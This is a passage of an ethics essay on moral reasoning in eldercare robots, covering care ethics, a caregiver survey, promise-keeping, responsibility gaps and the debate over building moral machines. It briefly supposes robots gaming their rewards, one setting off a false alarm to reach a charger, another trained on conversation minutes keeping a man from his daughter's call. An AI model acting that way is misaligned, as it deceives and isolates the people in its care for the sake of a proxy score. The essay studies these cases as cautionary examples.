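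In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan answer critics by pointing out that people also have to act before they agree on a moral theory. They think disagreement affects how to build moral machines but is no reason to reject them. This is right but incomplete, because a manufacturer can install a questionable choice in ten thousand homes, while a carer who makes the same choice does so for one resident.

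### Care as a relationship

Care ethics starts from people's dependence on one another and judges an action partly by its effect on their relationships. The psychologist Carol Gilligan developed it as a criticism of moral theories based on justice. The political theorist Joan Tronto described good care as attentive, responsible, competent and responsive to the person receiving it. According to Londoño and colleagues, van Wynsberghe used Gilligan's and Tronto's work to argue that care is a moral practice between people, and that designers shouldn't reduce it to a set of tasks.

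Suppose a nurse visits a resident every morning to take her blood pressure. They chat while the cuff inflates, and one day the nurse notices a pile of unopened letters and asks what is wrong. A robot could take the reading and save the nurse ten minutes. A score for this task would include the accurate reading and the time saved, but not the lost conversation. It might be better for the robot to do the laundry and leave the blood pressure to the nurse.

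Some caregivers in the 2026 study similarly described measuring vital signs as an opportunity for contact, and worried that nurses would lose the skill. Participants watched short videos of four kinds of robot and rated each from 1 to 7 on ethical questions.

| Robot's task | United States | Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver supplies | 6.11 | 6.21 |
| Help patients into bed | 5.82 | 6.15 |
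| Monitor vital signs | 5.85 | 6.07 |
| Help patients walk | 6.16 | 6.45 |

The monitoring robot, which took measurements, was rated about as low as the lifting robot, which could drop a patient. Participants' comments suggest different reasons for these ratings, since they feared accidents with the lifting robot and a loss of human contact with the monitoring robot. But all the ratings were high, and the averages for any two robots differed by less than 0.4 points across the whole sample. Participants had not used the robots, and the study did not include patients.

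Leineweber and colleagues report the argument that a robot may also improve the relationship between a resident and a carer by taking over strenuous tasks such as help in the bathroom. They use Misselhorn's distinction between goal-oriented care, such as bringing someone an object, and practice-oriented care, which includes the empathy and contact involved in bringing it. Most of the authors they reviewed think robots can't provide practice-oriented care. Some describe the distinction as the difference between taking care of someone and caring about them.

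Even if this limit is real, a robot can make room for human care. It could do chores during the nurse's visit and hold back reminders while the nurse and resident are talking. Leineweber and colleagues note that most devices can't tell when not to interrupt, though better perception could narrow this gap. Whether the nurse gets more time with residents also depends on the manager, who may use the robot to cut staff. The review found too little evidence for many claims about robots' effects on quality of life. Its literature search ended in March 2023, so later trials may have added evidence.

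Some care ethicists believe that people who prize their independence misunderstand what matters in care. Misselhorn thinks this view risks patronising such people. A woman who would rather be washed by a machine than by a stranger may understand relationships perfectly well.

### Self-control, motive and changing one's mind

A frightened resident asks a robot running Soar to stay with her for ten minutes, and it agrees. Staying scores 5, but three minutes later the newspaper arrives, and fetching it scores 6. Soar rechecks its preferences while the robot acts, so the robot leaves her to get the newspaper. A person with self-control would keep the promise even if something else became more attractive. Designers can add points for keeping a commitment, as the Andersons did in their eldercare robot, but the bonus must be small enough that the robot will break its promise if someone falls in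 the next room.

Misselhorn argues that artificial moral agents can't suffer from weakness of will, because they have no distress or self-interest to distract them from what they have concluded. This seems true of a robot that derives each action from fixed rules. A robot that learned to set off an alarm so it could enter the bedroom and charge would come closer to giving in to temptation.

Motive matters even when two robots behave alike. Suppose one company rewards its robot for a lonely man's wellbeing and another rewards its robot for minutes of conversation. Both robots talk to him every afternoon. When his daughter calls, the first robot brings him the phone, while the second keeps talking. One advantage of a readable architecture is that an inspector could predict this difference from the reward rule.

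The inspector couldn't tell from the rule whether either robot cares about him. Scheutz counts it as a harm when a person grows grateful to a helpful robot and bonds with it emotionally, although the robot can't return the feeling its behaviour suggests. A robot could reduce the risk by reminding its user that it is a robot, though some users may prefer not to be reminded.

A robot may also need to question its own rules. Suppose a daughter tells the robot to report all her mother's visitors, then uses the reports to keep her mother's friends away. A good human carer would stop reporting and ask whether the instruction was right. Misselhorn places such machines at what the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg called the conventional level of moral development. They follow the norms they receive but don't reflect on them.

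Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack the critical self-reflection that full autonomy requires, but they don't rule it out for future systems. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, considers machines that carry out moral rules without understanding them as people do. Such a machine could report the mother's visitors perfectly without grasping that the rule was meant to protect her.

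It isn't clear that a robot should be able to rewrite its values. Formosa and Ryan describe the roboticist Ronald Arkin's design for military robots, in which the software can revise its constraints based on the results of its actions, but only to make them stricter. This makes sense for a weapon, because holding fire is usually the more cautious choice. But a stricter rule can do harm in a care robot, which could leave other residents in pain if it stopped giving a painkiller after one bad reaction. For now, it seems safer for the robot to tell a person (in the visitors case, someone other than the daughter) that a rule is producing odd results and let that person change it.

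### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the cake robot's designer sets the harm weight at 1. The robot brings cake every evening to a resident with diabetes, and she ends up in hospital. An investigator reruns the decision and finds that the robot would have offered fruit if the designer had set the weight slightly higher.

The designer may still share the blame with others. The manufacturer approved the weight, and the care home bought the robot without asking about it. The resident may have known exactly what she was doing. Caregivers in the 2026 study raised the same difficulty when they asked whether the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer would be responsible if a robot injured a patient while lifting her.

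Formosa and Ryan discuss the claim that machines create a "responsibility gap". If a robot makes some decisions itself, its makers and owners may not be fully responsible for them, and nobody else is. The gap looks small when the robot relies on a hand-written weight, because a person chose the number. It is wider when the robot has learned from a resident's thanks to prefer cake. Even then, someone chose to reward the robot for being thanked and to let it keep learning in her home.

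Laws can fill part of the gap. Formosa and Ryan suggest holding manufacturers or owners legally responsible, or paying for injuries through compulsory insurance. They also discuss the comparison with a dog owner, who is responsible for an animal she can't fully control. Insurance would pay the resident's hospital bill, but it wouldn't satisfy relatives who want to see a particular person punished.

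Today's robots cannot be held responsible for what they do, and Misselhorn says explicitly that this is true of the artificial moral agents she describes. *There Is No Agency Without Attention* (Bello and Bridewell, 2017) observes that AI researchers have come to treat agency as acting to maximise reward, while lawyers and other scholars connect it with personal accountability. Bello and Bridewell describe a spectrum of control that they hope will lead to agents that people can hold responsible. Until such agents exist, blaming a robot would mainly help the people who chose its numerical settings. Yet Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people already tend to treat robots as morally responsible.

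Designers could easily start recording who chose each weight, what evidence they used, and who approved it. The record wouldn't settle who is liable, but it would make it harder for everyone involved to attribute the decision to the robot.

### Should anyone build moral machines?

Scheutz argues that autonomous robots will do harm in situations their designers didn't foresee. Because he considers banning such robots unrealistic, he concludes that the only way to minimise the harm is to build explicit ethical agents, which can recognise and resolve these situations much as people do.

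van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject this and the other usual reasons for building artificial moral agents. They make four main points against it:

- Working in a moral situation doesn't require a moral role. A therapy dog needs good training, not ethical reasoning. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises a human operator, who makes the decision.
- Engineers already prevent harm with safety features, such as the sensor that stops a lift door from closing on someone. If the goal is a safe robot, they should call it a safe robot.
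- People can limit where they use an unpredictable machine. Nobody worries about surprising moves from a program that only plays Go.
- If every device that might cause harm needed moral reasoning, so would phones and kettles.

They also fear that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. They want a moratorium on selling robots that claim to reason ethically, while research continues.

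Formosa and Ryan answer that safety is not enough when two people need help at once, when doing nothing would allow harm, or when safety conflicts with another value. A robot designed only for safety might insist that a patient take every pill, even if she has decided not to. But a robot can respect autonomy without reasoning about it. Dori, for example, stops after three prompts because its designers decided in advance that it should, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept it as a well-designed safe robot.

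Planning can also resolve Scheutz's own dilemma. The supervisor could authorize the robot in advance to give one dose of the harmless painkiller if nobody answers the phone, and the robot could follow that instruction without a moral theory.

One of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's examples, however, shows the limits of fixed safety features. A woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser stops it from starting. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the case to show how hard it is to program the right answer. But the breathalyser is a simple safety device that does no moral reasoning, and it traps the woman because it can't take the violence into account. When a machine does no moral reasoning, its designer makes the moral decision in advance, knowing less about the situation, though it is then clearer who should answer for it.

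The disagreement therefore depends on whether designers foresaw the situation and whether a person can help in time.

| | A person can be reached in time | Nobody can be reached in time |
|---|---|---|
| Designers foresaw the situation | Follow a rule or ask | Follow a rule or an advance instruction |
| Designers did not foresee it | Ask | The robot has to work out what to do |

Scheutz's argument is strong only for decisions in the bottom right corner. Neither he nor van Wynsberghe and Robbins estimate how many there are. There are probably few in a hospital with nurses on every floor, and there may be more in the home of someone who lives alone and has a poor internet connection.

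Unforeseen emergencies are also where a robot's moral reasoning is least reliable, because its rules and scores come from other situations and it may not notice that anything is wrong. Scheutz thinks researchers shouldn't wait to learn exactly what human moral competence consists of, which he admits nobody yet knows. His argument is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that a robot with today's methods would do better in such an emergency than one that called loudly for help.

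Companies could avoid the proposed moratorium because it applies only to robots whose makers claim they reason ethically. A company could sell the cake robot as a "diet assistant" without changing its software. A law that listed what a robot may refuse, report or do to a resident without her consent would be harder to avoid.
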